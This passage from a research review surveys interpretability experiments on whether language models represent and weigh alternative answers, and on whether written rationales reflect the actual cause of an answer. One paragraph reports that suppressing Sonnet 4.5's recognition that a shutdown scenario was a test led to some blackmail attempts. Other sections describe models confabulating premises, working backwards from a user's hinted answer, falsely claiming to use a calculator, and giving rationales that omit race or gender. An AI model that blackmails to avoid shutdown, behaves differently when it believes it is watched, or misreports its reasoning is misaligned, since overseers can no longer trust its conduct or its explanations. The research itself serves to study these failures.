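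The best predictor of failure was a weak presence of the original concept along its lens vector before the swap. The researchers measured this presence as the cosine similarity between the activity and the vector, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It was highest for countries and lowest for number words. The swap formula partly explains the link with failure, because the size of the change depends on the difference between the two coordinates. When a concept is barely present along its vector, there is little to exchange.

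A failed swap is therefore hard to interpret, because the model may not use the concept or may represent it in a direction the lens misses. The researchers give both explanations for number words. In the arithmetic prompt, the number's role also seems to matter. Swapping the computed results 21 and 42 changed the answer, but swapping the 4 or the 17, which are in the prompt, had essentially no effect. The model seems to do the first addition outside the lens directions and represent only the result in them.

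### A Spanish passage that stays Spanish

A swap can also fail to affect one task but succeed on another that uses the same information. In the experiment where the model reports a Spanish passage as French but continues it in Spanish, the researchers asked other questions that require knowing the language. The model's answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo for a famous author who wrote in the language, from "Hola" to "Bonjour" for the word for "hello", and from the peseta to the franc for the currency before the euro.

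In another task, the researchers inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage and asked the model whether the language changed partway through. The model answered yes with or without the swap. Across the eight passages, the swap changed the answers only when the model had to name the language or reason from it.

The researchers interpret this as a difference between flexible and automatic processing. A model is trained so extensively on continuing text that it may not need an explicit label for the language. The researchers made the swap at the tokens of the question, which may also have contributed, because attention could still copy grammar and vocabulary from the intact passage.

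The researchers did make the swap at every position in a similar experiment on line lengths. To continue text with fixed-width lines, a model has to estimate when to break each line. When the researchers asked the model how long the lines were, the lens showed numbers, and replacing those in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the number's first letter, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The same swap didn't affect where the model broke its lines, but the lens showed no numbers during that task, so there was almost nothing to swap.

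The wording of the task therefore matters when testing whether a model considers alternatives. Suppressing or replacing a diagnosis might change the model's answer when it is asked to name the disease, but not which symptom it writes next in a familiar kind of sentence. The researchers say they can't yet predict which tasks will depend on the lens directions.

### Choosing whether to repeat or switch

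One experiment comes closer than the others to a decision between two options. The prompt contains a history of the model's choices between A and B, ending in A, and a statement that the latest outcome made the model happy or sad. It instructs the model to consider whether to repeat its previous choice or switch, then answer with a single character. The model answers A in the happy version and B in the sad version.

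At the full stop that ends the prompt, the lens shows words such as "repeat" and "continuation" in the happy version, and "switch" and "change" in the sad one. The researchers replaced each prompt's strategy words in the model's activity with those from the other prompt. The model's choice changed from A to B in the happy version and from B to A in the sad one.

With only two possible answers, a disturbance could also have changed the choice, as in the test on medical hazards. This is less of a concern here because the choice changed in both directions, and damage that made the model prefer B would explain only the happy version. Nanda finds the experiment particularly convincing because he sees no reason for the model to represent "repeat" or "switch" at a full stop unless it will use that decision to choose a letter.

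The researchers also knew both options before they intervened, so they did not have to choose a runner-up after seeing the result. The options are general strategies rather than letters, so the model still has to combine the inserted strategy with its last choice to get the answer.

There is less evidence that the model weighs the options. The prompt names both strategies, but only the one that fits the outcome appears strongly in the lens. A model that followed a simple rule, repeating after a good outcome and switching after a bad one, would show the same pattern without comparing anything. Alternatively, the model may have compared the strategies in earlier layers or at earlier tokens, and the lens may be showing the result.

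The experiment could be extended to test whether the model weighs the two options. The prompt could describe a mildly disappointing outcome after a long series of good ones, which gives reasons for both. If the model weighs them, "repeat" and "switch" should both be present somewhere in it, and making the last outcome worse should strengthen "switch" and weaken "repeat". Removing "repeat" without inserting "switch" would show whether "switch" takes over on its own. The paper describes neither variation, and it gives no success rate over a larger set of such prompts.

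### Removing concepts with the lens

The researchers also removed lens content without replacing it. At every token position, across a range of layers, they projected out the ten most active lens vectors, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance hardly changed on multiple-choice questions or on judging whether a text was positive or negative. Performance on maths problems fell much less if the model could write out its steps, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

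On ordinary text, the model remained fluent after the removal, but its predictions became more generic. It no longer used what it had inferred from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. An answer that appears after a removal may therefore be only a generic default, like "Albany" in the Dallas case.

Removing a concept can even make the model more likely to say it. One experiment used 63 items that each implied something, such as a country, without naming it. For example, a sentence mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the model had to name either the country described or a different one. The model normally did both tasks well on these items.

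Ablating the implied concept's lens vector late in the model, at 75% to 92% of its depth, made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Ablating it earlier, at 38% to 54%, still let the model name France when asked to. But when the model was supposed to name another country, it wrongly said "France" about five times as often as before. Ablating a different concept from the same category had a much smaller effect.

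The model apparently needs an early representation of France to avoid it. This could confound any test that suppresses the model's leading answer to find out what else it is considering. For example, a model asked what else could be wrong with a patient may need to represent the leading diagnosis to exclude it. Suppressing that representation could then make the model repeat the diagnosis, even if it had others available.

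The researchers also ablated the model's recognition that it is being tested. In a simulated office, Sonnet 4.5 discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Early in the prompt, the lens shows "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers ablated these and related words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. In most runs it still refused on ethical grounds. Nanda expects that there is a real effect, but points out that the ablation may partly work by stopping the model from writing words like "test", and that what the model writes influences what it does next. Banning those words from the output while leaving the internal activity alone would help separate the two effects.

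### Concepts that need more than one word

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can miss concepts whose names take several tokens. In the blackmail scenario, it shows only "black" where the model seems to represent "blackmail". Many disease names are long and rare enough to have the same problem, so the lens in its basic form may be poorly suited to repeating the preeclampsia experiment.

Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness make a broader version of this objection in the external commentary. The vocabulary contains several tokens for the same idea, such as "dog", "Dog" and the French "chien", and punctuation marks that stand for no idea. The concepts a model computes with may be divided up quite differently, so the researchers expect the lens directions to match part of that set only approximately.

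To handle longer names, the researchers developed a variant called the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. They averaged the model's activity at the end of those passages, subtracted the average for all the other words, and corrected for how activity normally varies. This gives a direction for the whole word, however many tokens it has.

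These directions made it possible to swap people whose names take several tokens. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian". Swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the answer to "German", but swapping only the first tokens of the two names did not work. In a test of 112 swaps, the ordinary J-lens did much worse on concepts of more than one token, while the template lens worked about equally well at every length.

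Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the answer too early. It is trained on moments when the model is about to output a word, so it may not distinguish representing a concept from preparing to output it. This mistake is more of a problem for a study of alternatives, because a runner-up is a concept the model is not about to output.

Neither version shows how concepts relate to each other. The researchers note that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model has connected them. Similarly, a list with two diseases could mean that the model is undecided between them, has ruled one out, or has noticed that one can cause the other. An intervention can sometimes distinguish these cases.

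### Whether concepts compete

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, an account of human consciousness in which the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many processes at once, and contents compete to enter this shared workspace. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, responded to the paper in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They see many similarities between the lens directions and such a workspace, but objected that an early draft of the paper had not shown competition. In people, a stimulus at the threshold of awareness either enters the workspace fully or fades away, and one that enters can keep others out.

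This objection bears directly on weighing, since competition is what the medical and rhyme experiments failed to find. In reply, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 deliberately ambiguous words. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", they filled the blank with a mixture of two countries, by combining the lists of numbers with which the model represents their names at the input:

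e = (1 − m)e(B) + m e(A)

Here m is the share of country A. At each layer, they measured where the resulting activity h lay on the line between the activity for pure B and that for pure A:

s = (h − h(B))·(h(A) − h(B)) / |h(A) − h(B)|²

This gives 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. They did this for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences.

In the early layers, s rose smoothly as the share of A increased. From about 38% of the model's depth onward, it stayed close to 0 or 1 and jumped from one to the other at a threshold. When the mixture was most ambiguous, the model settled on one country in some sentences and on the other in others, with few results in between. Dehaene and Naccache acknowledge that this partly answers their objection.

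The result looks like competition, but it is hard to be sure because raising the share of A always lowers the share of B. If each country had its own threshold at a share of about a half, and neither affected the other, A would switch on just as B switched off, and s would jump in the same way. The sentence-by-sentence results are better evidence of competition, because independent thresholds should fairly often leave both countries on or both off, which would give values near the middle. A cleaner test would keep the amount of B fixed while increasing A. If B became weaker, A would be suppressing it.

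Even if the countries do compete, they are two interpretations of a single word, and a sentence about one destination can refer to only one of them, whereas two diagnoses can both remain possible after the model has read every symptom. In another experiment, the researchers told the model to think about both citrus fruits and farm animals while it copied an unrelated sentence. At tokens where one topic was visible in the lens, the other was also visible 46% of the time, compared with 53% in a control that paired readings from separate prompts. The two topics apparently had little effect on each other, which suggests that concepts don't generally exclude each other.

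The results were different when the model had to think about citrus fruits while calculating 3² − 2. The topic and the computed answer shared a token only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in the control, and the answer became visible in 72% of trials instead of 95%. So there is some competition for space, but it seems to depend on how much work a task takes. If two diagnoses displaced each other in this way, that would not necessarily mean that evidence for one counted against the other.

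Dehaene and Naccache also thought 25 concepts at once was a lot, since people can hold only three or four items in working memory. They suspected that many of the 25 were different aspects of the same idea. The researchers tested this by having the model read lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, the lens showed only about six of the words the model had read so far across all the relevant layers, and one or two at any single layer.

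When all the words in the list belonged to one category, such as animals, the lens showed nearly all of them after the model had read only the first few. After "shark" alone, the lens already showed "whale" and "fish". A second diagnosis could likewise appear beside the first simply because the two are related. To count as an alternative, it should at least be more prominent than other diseases that are just as closely related to the first but don't fit the patient's symptoms.

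## Steering the answer before the reasons are written

After Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the concept of preeclampsia in a model, the model gave a new diagnosis as the reason for its new question. A rationale like this may describe how the model reached its answer, or the model may have composed it to fit an answer it already had. Many models write their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before their answer. Even then, the order of the text doesn't show which explanation is right, because the answer may be present in the model's activity before it writes the first word of reasoning.

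In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for answers a model had formed before writing its reasons, changed those answers inside the model, and examined the reasoning that followed.

### Reading the answer in advance

The experiments used five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sport is plausible. In one anachronism question, a man speaks into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:".

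The researchers recorded the residual stream at that final colon. They averaged it over the training questions that the model went on to answer with yes, did the same for no, and took the difference:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The score for a new question is the cosine similarity between the activity and w, which should be higher if the model is going to answer yes. The table shows how well the score predicted the answers, measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen yes question scores higher than a randomly chosen no question. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

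| Task | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Social acceptability | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Sports | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.924 | 0.956 |
| Logic | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 | 0.688 | 0.878 |

The score seems to track what the model will answer, not just the correct answer. Gemma 2 2B answered 77% of the anachronism questions correctly, so a direction that tracked the truth perfectly would have predicted the model's answers with an AUC of about 0.8.

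Logic is the exception. Cox and colleagues suggest that the models work out these answers while writing, since written reasoning improved accuracy most on this task. The comparison between tasks supports this explanation, but the results for individual models don't. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from writing out its logic (from 65% to 90% correct), yet its answers were the most predictable. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing, and its answers were the least predictable, possibly because it was often guessing.

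Two simpler tests changed the text instead of the activity. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing the reasoning with a similar version that implied the opposite answer changed many more, between 52% and 78% on the anachronism questions. These models usually have an answer before they write their reasoning, but different reasoning can still change it.

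### Changing the answer

A model does not necessarily use an answer that researchers can read from its activity. In *ChainSearch* (2026), a study of an arithmetic search task, researchers could read from a model's activity whether its reasoning was correct, but steering the activity along the direction that indicated correctness did not consistently improve the reasoning.

Cox and colleagues therefore steered along w, at the layer where it predicted answers best and at every token after the prompt. Positive doses push towards yes and negative ones towards no, and they tried doses of up to 20 in each direction. Because w is the difference between the average "yes" activity and the average "no" activity, a dose of 1 covers the whole distance between them, and most of these doses go far beyond anything in an ordinary run. They steered only on questions that the model had answered correctly,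 so every flip produced a wrong answer.

As a control, they steered along a random direction at right angles to w and of the same length. They used a new random direction for each question. If flips came only from pushing the model into an unnatural state, the random directions should have caused about as many flips as w.

In all 20 combinations, steering along w was more effective than the control. The paper plots flip rates against dose instead of giving one figure for each combination. The control also flipped many answers, levelling off at around 50%, the rate expected from a model so disrupted that it guesses. The gap was widest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Steering along w was no more effective in these models than in the smaller ones, but random directions disturbed them less. At high doses, so many responses lacked a readable answer that the researchers ended most of the curves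 early.

These results show that steering along the direction can change the answer, but they provide little evidence about whether the model considered the alternative. Subtracting w weakens yes and strengthens no at the same time, so the researchers supplied the new answer, as they would in a swap. The model also had no third answer it could give instead.

### False premises and conclusions that do not follow

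The new reasoning is more informative. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether the reasoning in the flipped responses contained a false premise and whether its conclusion followed.

Some responses drew a valid conclusion from a false premise, which Cox and colleagues call confabulation. In one example, the model is asked whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi and a basketball shot is plausible. Without steering, it gives a true premise and answers no. When steered towards yes, it writes that Messi is a basketball player, which would make the sentence plausible.

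Other responses showed non-entailment, meaning that their premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. In one question, limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand, and the model has to judge whether it is plausible that limes are the cheapest. The steered model wrote that limes are the cheapest, then answered that the statement is implausible.

Many responses had both faults, and their share grew with steering strength, as expected if strong steering damages reasoning in general. To check the judge's consistency, the researchers had it classify 200 responses twice. In the first run, it labeled 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and 108 as both. It labeled the remaining five sound, which must be a mistake, since all the answers were wrong. The two runs agreed on 81.5% of the labels.

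One of the other explanations Cox and colleagues consider for the flips is that steering simply makes the model reason badly. They cite the control direction and the confabulations as evidence against this. In the confabulations, the model produces a false premise that supports exactly the answer it goes on to give, which would be unlikely if its reasoning had collapsed.

Another possible explanation is that steering changes the reasoning, which then changes the answer as it normally would. In that case, w would represent something about the topic rather than an answer. The researchers reply that in the non-entailment cases, the answer changed even though the reasoning still supported the old answer.

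They do not rule out a third explanation. The steering was still on when the model wrote its final answer, so it may have pushed that answer directly towards "yes" or "no". Stopping the steering just before the answer would test this, but they leave that to future work. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which steers models towards emotions such as fear, shows that this is feasible, since it includes a version that steers only the reasoning.

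The replies to the first two explanations rely on different model responses. A confabulated premise could itself have changed the answer, especially as the same models often followed misleading reasoning when the researchers supplied it. When the conclusion doesn't follow from the reasoning, steering could have changed the last few words directly. The results can therefore be explained without any response in which a settled answer shaped its own justification, although that remains a natural reading of the confabulations. Cox and colleagues conclude that the direction is available before the reasoning and affects the answer, but they don't claim that steering edits a stored commitment. They also suspect that the direction represents general concepts such as "implausible", which imply an answer in context.

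### Models trained to deliberate

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, so their written reasoning might affect their answers more. When Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B, steering flipped barely more answers than the control did, even for anachronisms, where the answer was still easy to read before the model wrote its reasoning.

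Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with two other reasoning models. They studied the decision whether to call a tool, such as a function that changes a speaker's volume. They could predict this decision from the activity before the first word of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both sets of test questions. They then steered the models along the difference between the average activity before a tool call and the average activity before a reply without one. The table gives the share of decisions that changed at the highest steering strength, and each figure is based on 100 examples.

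| Model and test set | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the decisions. But again the steering continued throughout the response, including the decision.

In one example, a user asks the model to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Normally, the model explains that it can't play music. When steered towards a tool call, it notes that the request is not about volume, hesitates, and then concludes that the user must want the volume set to 100.

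The steered reasoning was usually longer, and passages like this look a lot like weighing the options because the model writes down reasons for both. But the prompt supported one option while the steering pushed towards the other at every token, so some back-and-forth would be likely even if the model never compares options without steering.

On When2Call, the highest steering dose induced a tool call from Qwen3-4B in 62% of cases when the model wrote out its reasoning, but in only 29% when it answered directly. Steering probably worked partly through the written reasoning, with each slightly biased sentence influencing the next. If it acted only on the final choice, writing out the reasoning should not have made it so much more effective.

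### Patching a written step

A model may instead use the steps it writes. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) tested this in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* with questions that require the model to look up two to six facts in the prompt. The facts are about made-up names, so the model can't know the answers from its training.

In an example with invented names, the prompt includes three facts: Tov's guide is Grunk, Grunk's rival is Pell, and Sarn's rival is Dax. Asked for the rival of Tov's guide, the model writes "Grunk" as its first step and "Pell" as its second, then answers "Pell". The researchers also prepare a counterfactual prompt in which Tov's guide is Sarn, and save the model's activity where it writes "Sarn". They then run the original prompt and insert the saved activity where the model wrote "Grunk". If the next step uses what is represented there, the answer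 should change to "Dax".

This is a stricter test than checking whether the answer changes at all, because random damage would rarely produce "Dax". The table shows how often the answer changed to the predicted one in Qwen3-4B. The patches at a written step and at a random position were made at layer 8 of 36.

| Intervention | Changed to the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Patching the written step | 76.9% |
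| Inserting the same activity at a random position | 11.3% |
| Patching the fact in the prompt, then writing all the steps again | 83% |
| Patching after the model has answered | 0% |
| Editing the written word itself | 88.2% |

Patching at a random position shows that the effect depends on where the activity is inserted. Stating the fact in the prompt gives a rough upper limit for this method, and patching after the answer confirms that the scoring doesn't produce changes by itself. In a fourth control, the researchers inserted a name that came from an unrelated question and did not appear in the prompt. The model answered with that name in only 1% to 15% of cases, so it does not simply repeat whatever they insert.

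The last step in each chain is the answer itself, so patching that step only shows that the model copies it. The last step makes up half of the steps in two-step questions but only a sixth in six-step ones. The success rate stayed between 75% and 79% for every length, so copying can't explain the result.

On the same cases, editing the text changed the answer 11.4 percentage points more often than patching. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing, the usual test, exaggerates how much models use their written steps. Patching may instead underestimate it, because a patch at layer 8, unlike a text edit, leaves the original word intact in the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it.

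The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its written steps. Patching changed the answer as predicted in 54.8% of cases overall, and the rate fell from 68.4% on two-step questions to 29.7% on six-step ones.

These results are compatible with those of Cox and colleagues. A model can decide whether an iPhone belongs at Iwo Jima before it writes anything, because that takes only one judgement. Following six arbitrary facts in sequence is much harder to do without writing, and every step is necessary.

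Most reasoning includes steps that the answer doesn't need. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) studied maths problems that five reasoning models could rarely solve without a chain of thought. They took the shortest opening part of the reasoning that was enough for the right answer, then removed as many steps as they could while keeping the answer right. Only 18% to 31% of the steps had to stay. A sentence that mentions an alternative could easily be one of the unnecessary steps.

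### Working backwards from a hint

Lindsey and colleagues describe a chain of thought in which a step depends on the answer that comes after it. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't easily calculate this cosine without a tool, but it wrote 0.8, the value needed to make the answer 4.

In the attribution graph, features for the suggested "4" combine with features for dividing by 5 to lead to 0.8. When the researchers inhibited the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", the model moved away from writing 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new one.

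Nothing in the text shows this. In radians, the true cosine is about 0.76, so even a reader who checked the step might assume the model had computed it and rounded to 0.8.

Without a hint, the model claimed to have used a calculator it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. When the model was asked for the square root of 0.64 instead, the graph showed it working from the root of 64. It did some second-guessing, but a wrong suggestion from the user did not change its final answer. A hint therefore seems to steer the reasoning most easily when the model has no reliable way of getting the answer itself.

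Inhibiting the hint shows which information the written step depended on, but it doesn't show that the model compared 0.8 with other values. The graph suggests it didn't, since it needed only the hint and the number 5.

A rationale can also be wrong when the answer is right and nobody has intervened. To add 36 and 59, the same model uses two paths in parallel. One estimates that the sum is somewhere near 92, and the other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers also computed a graph for the longer conversation that included this question, and found the same parallel paths.

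Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but developed its own method of adding because that method produced correct sums. The same could be true of medicine. A model that has read thousands of case reports can write a convincing differential diagnosis regardless of how it chose its answer.

### Accepting a word as intended

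A question about a model's intentions should be harder to answer from textbook knowledge. In a later study, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to say the first word that came to mind when they read a sentence. He then replaced the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually replied that it was an accident.

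Lindsey repeated the test, this time adding the concept of bread to the model's activity while it read the sentence, before the forced reply. Claude Opus 4.1 then often said it had intended the word and invented a reason for it. In one case it backed away from its own reason as too strange.

He tested 50 pairs of sentences and words with several controls. Adding an unrelated concept did not have the same effect, and neither did adding the right concept after the forced word. If adding the concept had only made the model more likely to talk about bread, it should have worked at either point. The model's verdict apparently depends on its earlier activity as well as the words in the conversation.

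*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar result in Llama-3.1-70B. In one test, the model chose a food and described it, then had to report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. The researchers replaced what the model had stored about the request with what it stores when asked specifically about haggis. The model then wrongly reported that someone had interfered with the answer it had freely chosen. The replacement had this effect for all eight topics they tried, though for some only with the right timing.

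The reverse also worked. When the researchers forced an opening about haggis, the model normally reported interference, but not if they also replaced the stored request. Across five topics, the replacement reduced the probability of such a report from 56–99% to below 1% for four topics and 16% for the fifth.

The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the verdict. The model therefore seems to compare its answer with the stored request only when asked. A rationale written after an answer could likewise be reconstructed afterward, even if it draws on real traces of what came before.

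Lindsey suggests that a simple check of whether a word fits the earlier activity could explain his result. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises a similar doubt about experiments in which models notice an added concept, a result *Latent Introspection* (2026) repeats in an open model. The models may be detecting and reporting something irregular without representing their own states. Either way, the reason Claude gave for "bread" can't have been the real one, because the researcher supplied the word.

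### Reasons that leave out the cause

In hiring decisions, the problem is usually what the rationale omits. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models résumés that were identical except for names or other details suggesting the candidate's race or gender. When the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with differences of up to 12 percentage points in how often they recommended an interview.

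The researchers searched the written reasoning of several commercial models and found no mention of race or gender. This held even for 63 résumés they examined especially closely, where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender.

In four open models, they changed the internal representation directly. For race and for gender, they found a direction u and the midpoint b between the two groups' average positions along it, then moved the activity to that midpoint:

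h ← h − (h·u − b)u

This edit avoids setting the component to zero, as ablation does. Zeroing it had severely impaired the Gemma-3 models in early trials. The edit reduced the differences to less than 2.5 points in every case and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, although the researchers had found the directions using separate examples that signalled race and gender more openly. Overall acceptance rates in unbiased settings changed by at most 1.8 points, so the edit did not simply make the models more lenient or more strict.

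*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions are much more sensitive to race, gender and disability in such decisions than models trained only on ordinary text, and that their internal representations shift in matching directions.

Karvonen and Marks checked the rationales of commercial models and edited the activity of open ones, so they did not do both on any single model. Comparing résumés is enough to show that the rationales left out something that affected the decision. But comparing an open model's rationales before and after the edit would show whether the stated reasons change with the decision, for example from praising a candidate's experience to finding it too narrow.

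### When a changed rationale is evidence

If the new answer alone would have led to the same text, a changed rationale does not support the claim that the model considered an alternative. The simplest way to check this is to have an unaltered model justify the new answer, but the preeclampsia experiment did not include that check.

The evidence is stronger if the intervention ends before the model starts writing its rationale and the rationale still supports the alternative. It is stronger still if the rationale affects the answer. For example, a model might write that a patient's pain could come from the gallbladder and then write a question about appetite. Replacing the model's activity for "gallbladder" with its activity for "kidney" should then change the question to one about the kidney. If the question stays the same, the sentence about the gallbladder probably didn't affect it.

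A sentence that passes this test may still show only that the model used the alternative after the intervention. An experiment could show that the alternative played a part beforehand only if the rationale reflected it in an unaltered run, or under an intervention too weak to change the answer. To show that the model weighed the two answers, the experiment would also have to find that new evidence for the favourite weakens the written case for the runner-up, and that patching that written case changes how strongly the model prefers the favourite.

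A rationale that never mentions the alternative is weak evidence that the model ignored it. The hiring models did not mention race or gender either. In the experiment with the Spanish passage, the concept that determined which language the model named did not affect which language it wrote in.

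## Cases where both alternatives are known in advance

Some tasks have so few plausible answers that researchers can name both candidates before they intervene, as in the choice between repeating and switching. When they suppress a diagnosis or a rhyme, they often learn what the runner-up is only from the result. Knowing both candidates in advance lets researchers track the strength of each throughout the computation, which they need to do to test whether the model weighs them against each other.

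### A sentence with two readings

The words "After the politician signed the bill" can continue in two ways. Most readers assume that the politician signed the bill, so they expect a comma and then the main clause. But the next word could also be "was", as in "After the politician signed the bill was sent to the printers". Here "the bill" begins the main clause, and the sentence doesn't say what the politician signed. Linguists call this a garden-path sentence because its beginning leads readers towards the wrong structure. Psychologists use such sentences to study whether people follow one reading at a time or several in parallel.

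*The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* (2021) had language models continue ambiguous sentence openings many times and counted how many continuations fitted each reading. The models could produce both kinds, and adding words that settled the structure often shifted the proportions towards the correct reading. But a model could produce both kinds of continuation without representing two structures. In *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues therefore trained probes (simple classifiers) to read partial sentence structures from a model's activity. The probes predicted which reading the model preferred, and the researchers could also use them to change that preference.

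In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) looked for the individual features behind each reading. They mainly studied Pythia-70m, a very small open model, and repeated the work on Gemma-2-2B. They used 24 sentences like the one about the politician and 24 like "The guitarist knew the song", which can end there or continue with "was too long". For each sentence, they compared the probability of "was" with that of the punctuation mark that fits the usual reading.

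Pythia preferred a comma to "was" after "signed the bill", but preferred "was" after "knew the song". When Hanna and Mueller replaced "signed" with "rejected", which needs an object, the comma became more likely relative to "was". When they replaced it with "arrived", which can't take an object, Pythia's preference for the comma almost disappeared, though the model should have preferred "was".

### Features for each reading

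To find the features that mattered, Hanna and Mueller estimated how much the preference would change if they set each feature to zero. Doing this separately for tens of thousands of features would take too long, so they used an approximation. With m for the difference between the two probabilities and a for the feature's activation,

effect ≈ a × average slope of m with respect to a

where the average covers ten points between zero and the normal activation. They kept 65 features for the "signed" sentences and 155 for the "knew" sentences, and labelled them all by hand.

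Most of these features only detect a particular word, such as "the", but later layers have features for sentence structure. Features for objects favour a comma after "signed the bill", while features for subjects favour "was". Another feature responds to the ends of subordinate clauses. Activity at "bill" fits the usual reading, and activity at "signed" fits the other one.

On the ambiguous sentences, more than half of the structural features for each reading were active on average. The two averages therefore add up to more than 100%, which is possible only if some sentences activated features for both readings. Hanna and Mueller also used probes like those of Eisape and colleagues to detect the relation between the verb and the noun. The probes gave both readings a moderate probability in every layer except the last, where they worked poorly.

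This is better evidence for the representation claim than the biliary features in the preeclampsia case, because the sentence allows both readings and the researchers chose the features for their estimated influence on the two continuations. But they measured the features' activity only on the ambiguous sentences. If the subject features were just as active in "After the politician rejected the bill", they might be responding to any noun in that position, whether or not the second reading is possible.

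Changing the verb is a less clear test of whether a model weighs two readings against each other than changing a patient's symptoms could be for two diagnoses. Unlike two diagnoses, the two readings can't both be right, so any word that makes one more likely is evidence against the other. A model could therefore respond correctly by scoring each reading separately. To find out whether one representation suppresses the other, researchers have to change the representations themselves.

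### Switching from one reading to the other

Hanna and Mueller changed the features for the two readings. At the word "bill", they set the object features to zero and the subject features to 2.0, several times the average activity of the features for either reading. They also moved the end-of-clause signal from "bill" to "signed". After these changes, Pythia preferred "was" to the comma. The opposite changes made it prefer a full stop after "The guitarist knew the song". Changing the same number of randomly chosen features had no effect. The results were the same on 15,900 sentences, though the researchers had found the features using only a small subset of them.

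In Gemma-2-2B, the same method reversed the preference in the "signed" sentences. In the "knew" sentences, it raised the probability of the full stop from 0.0005% to 0.4% and lowered that of "was" to about one in a billion. The full stop was now more likely than "was", but the two together had less than 1% of the probability, so the rest must have gone to other words, as Hanna and Mueller point out. Even when researchers name both candidates in advance, they need to check what happens to other answers.

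The researchers strengthened one reading while removing the other, so the result resembles a swap and doesn't test the fallback claim. Removing only the object features would test it. If researchers removed them in one layer, they could also test for weighing by checking whether the subject features in later layers became more active.

Hanna and Mueller mapped connections between features but did not test what the connections do. They note that some could be "NOT relations", in which one feature turns another off. Competition would require this kind of connection. They conclude that the models represent both readings, but leave open whether any mechanism decides between them.

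Their selection also left out a lot. They measured how much of the model's preference the selected features could reproduce alone, where 1 is a perfect match, and got 0.20 for the "knew" sentences and 3.48 for the "signed" sentences. The second score probably means that they missed many features that favour the comma. Even if no selected feature suppressed another, the suppression could still come from the features they missed.

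### The questions afterwards

People who read "The boy fed the chicken smiled" often say, when asked afterwards, that the boy fed the chicken. Their first interpretation persists, even though in the correct reading someone fed the boy. Hanna and Mueller asked the models such questions to see whether the models would reuse the features that had represented the two readings.

Pythia gave the same answer to nearly every question, so only Gemma's results are informative. Gemma answered 83.3% of questions correctly for one sentence type and 70.9% for the other. Almost none of the features that influenced its answers had also influenced the continuation. Shared features made up 0% of all features in either set for the "knew" type and 0.2% for the "signed" type. Strengthening or removing the subject and object features also hardly changed the answers. Many of the features that did influence the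 answers, including one active on phrases like "Of course", just favoured "Yes" or "No".

A model can therefore represent two alternatives while choosing its next word but make little use of those representations when someone later asks about the sentence.

### Uncertainty and ease of steering

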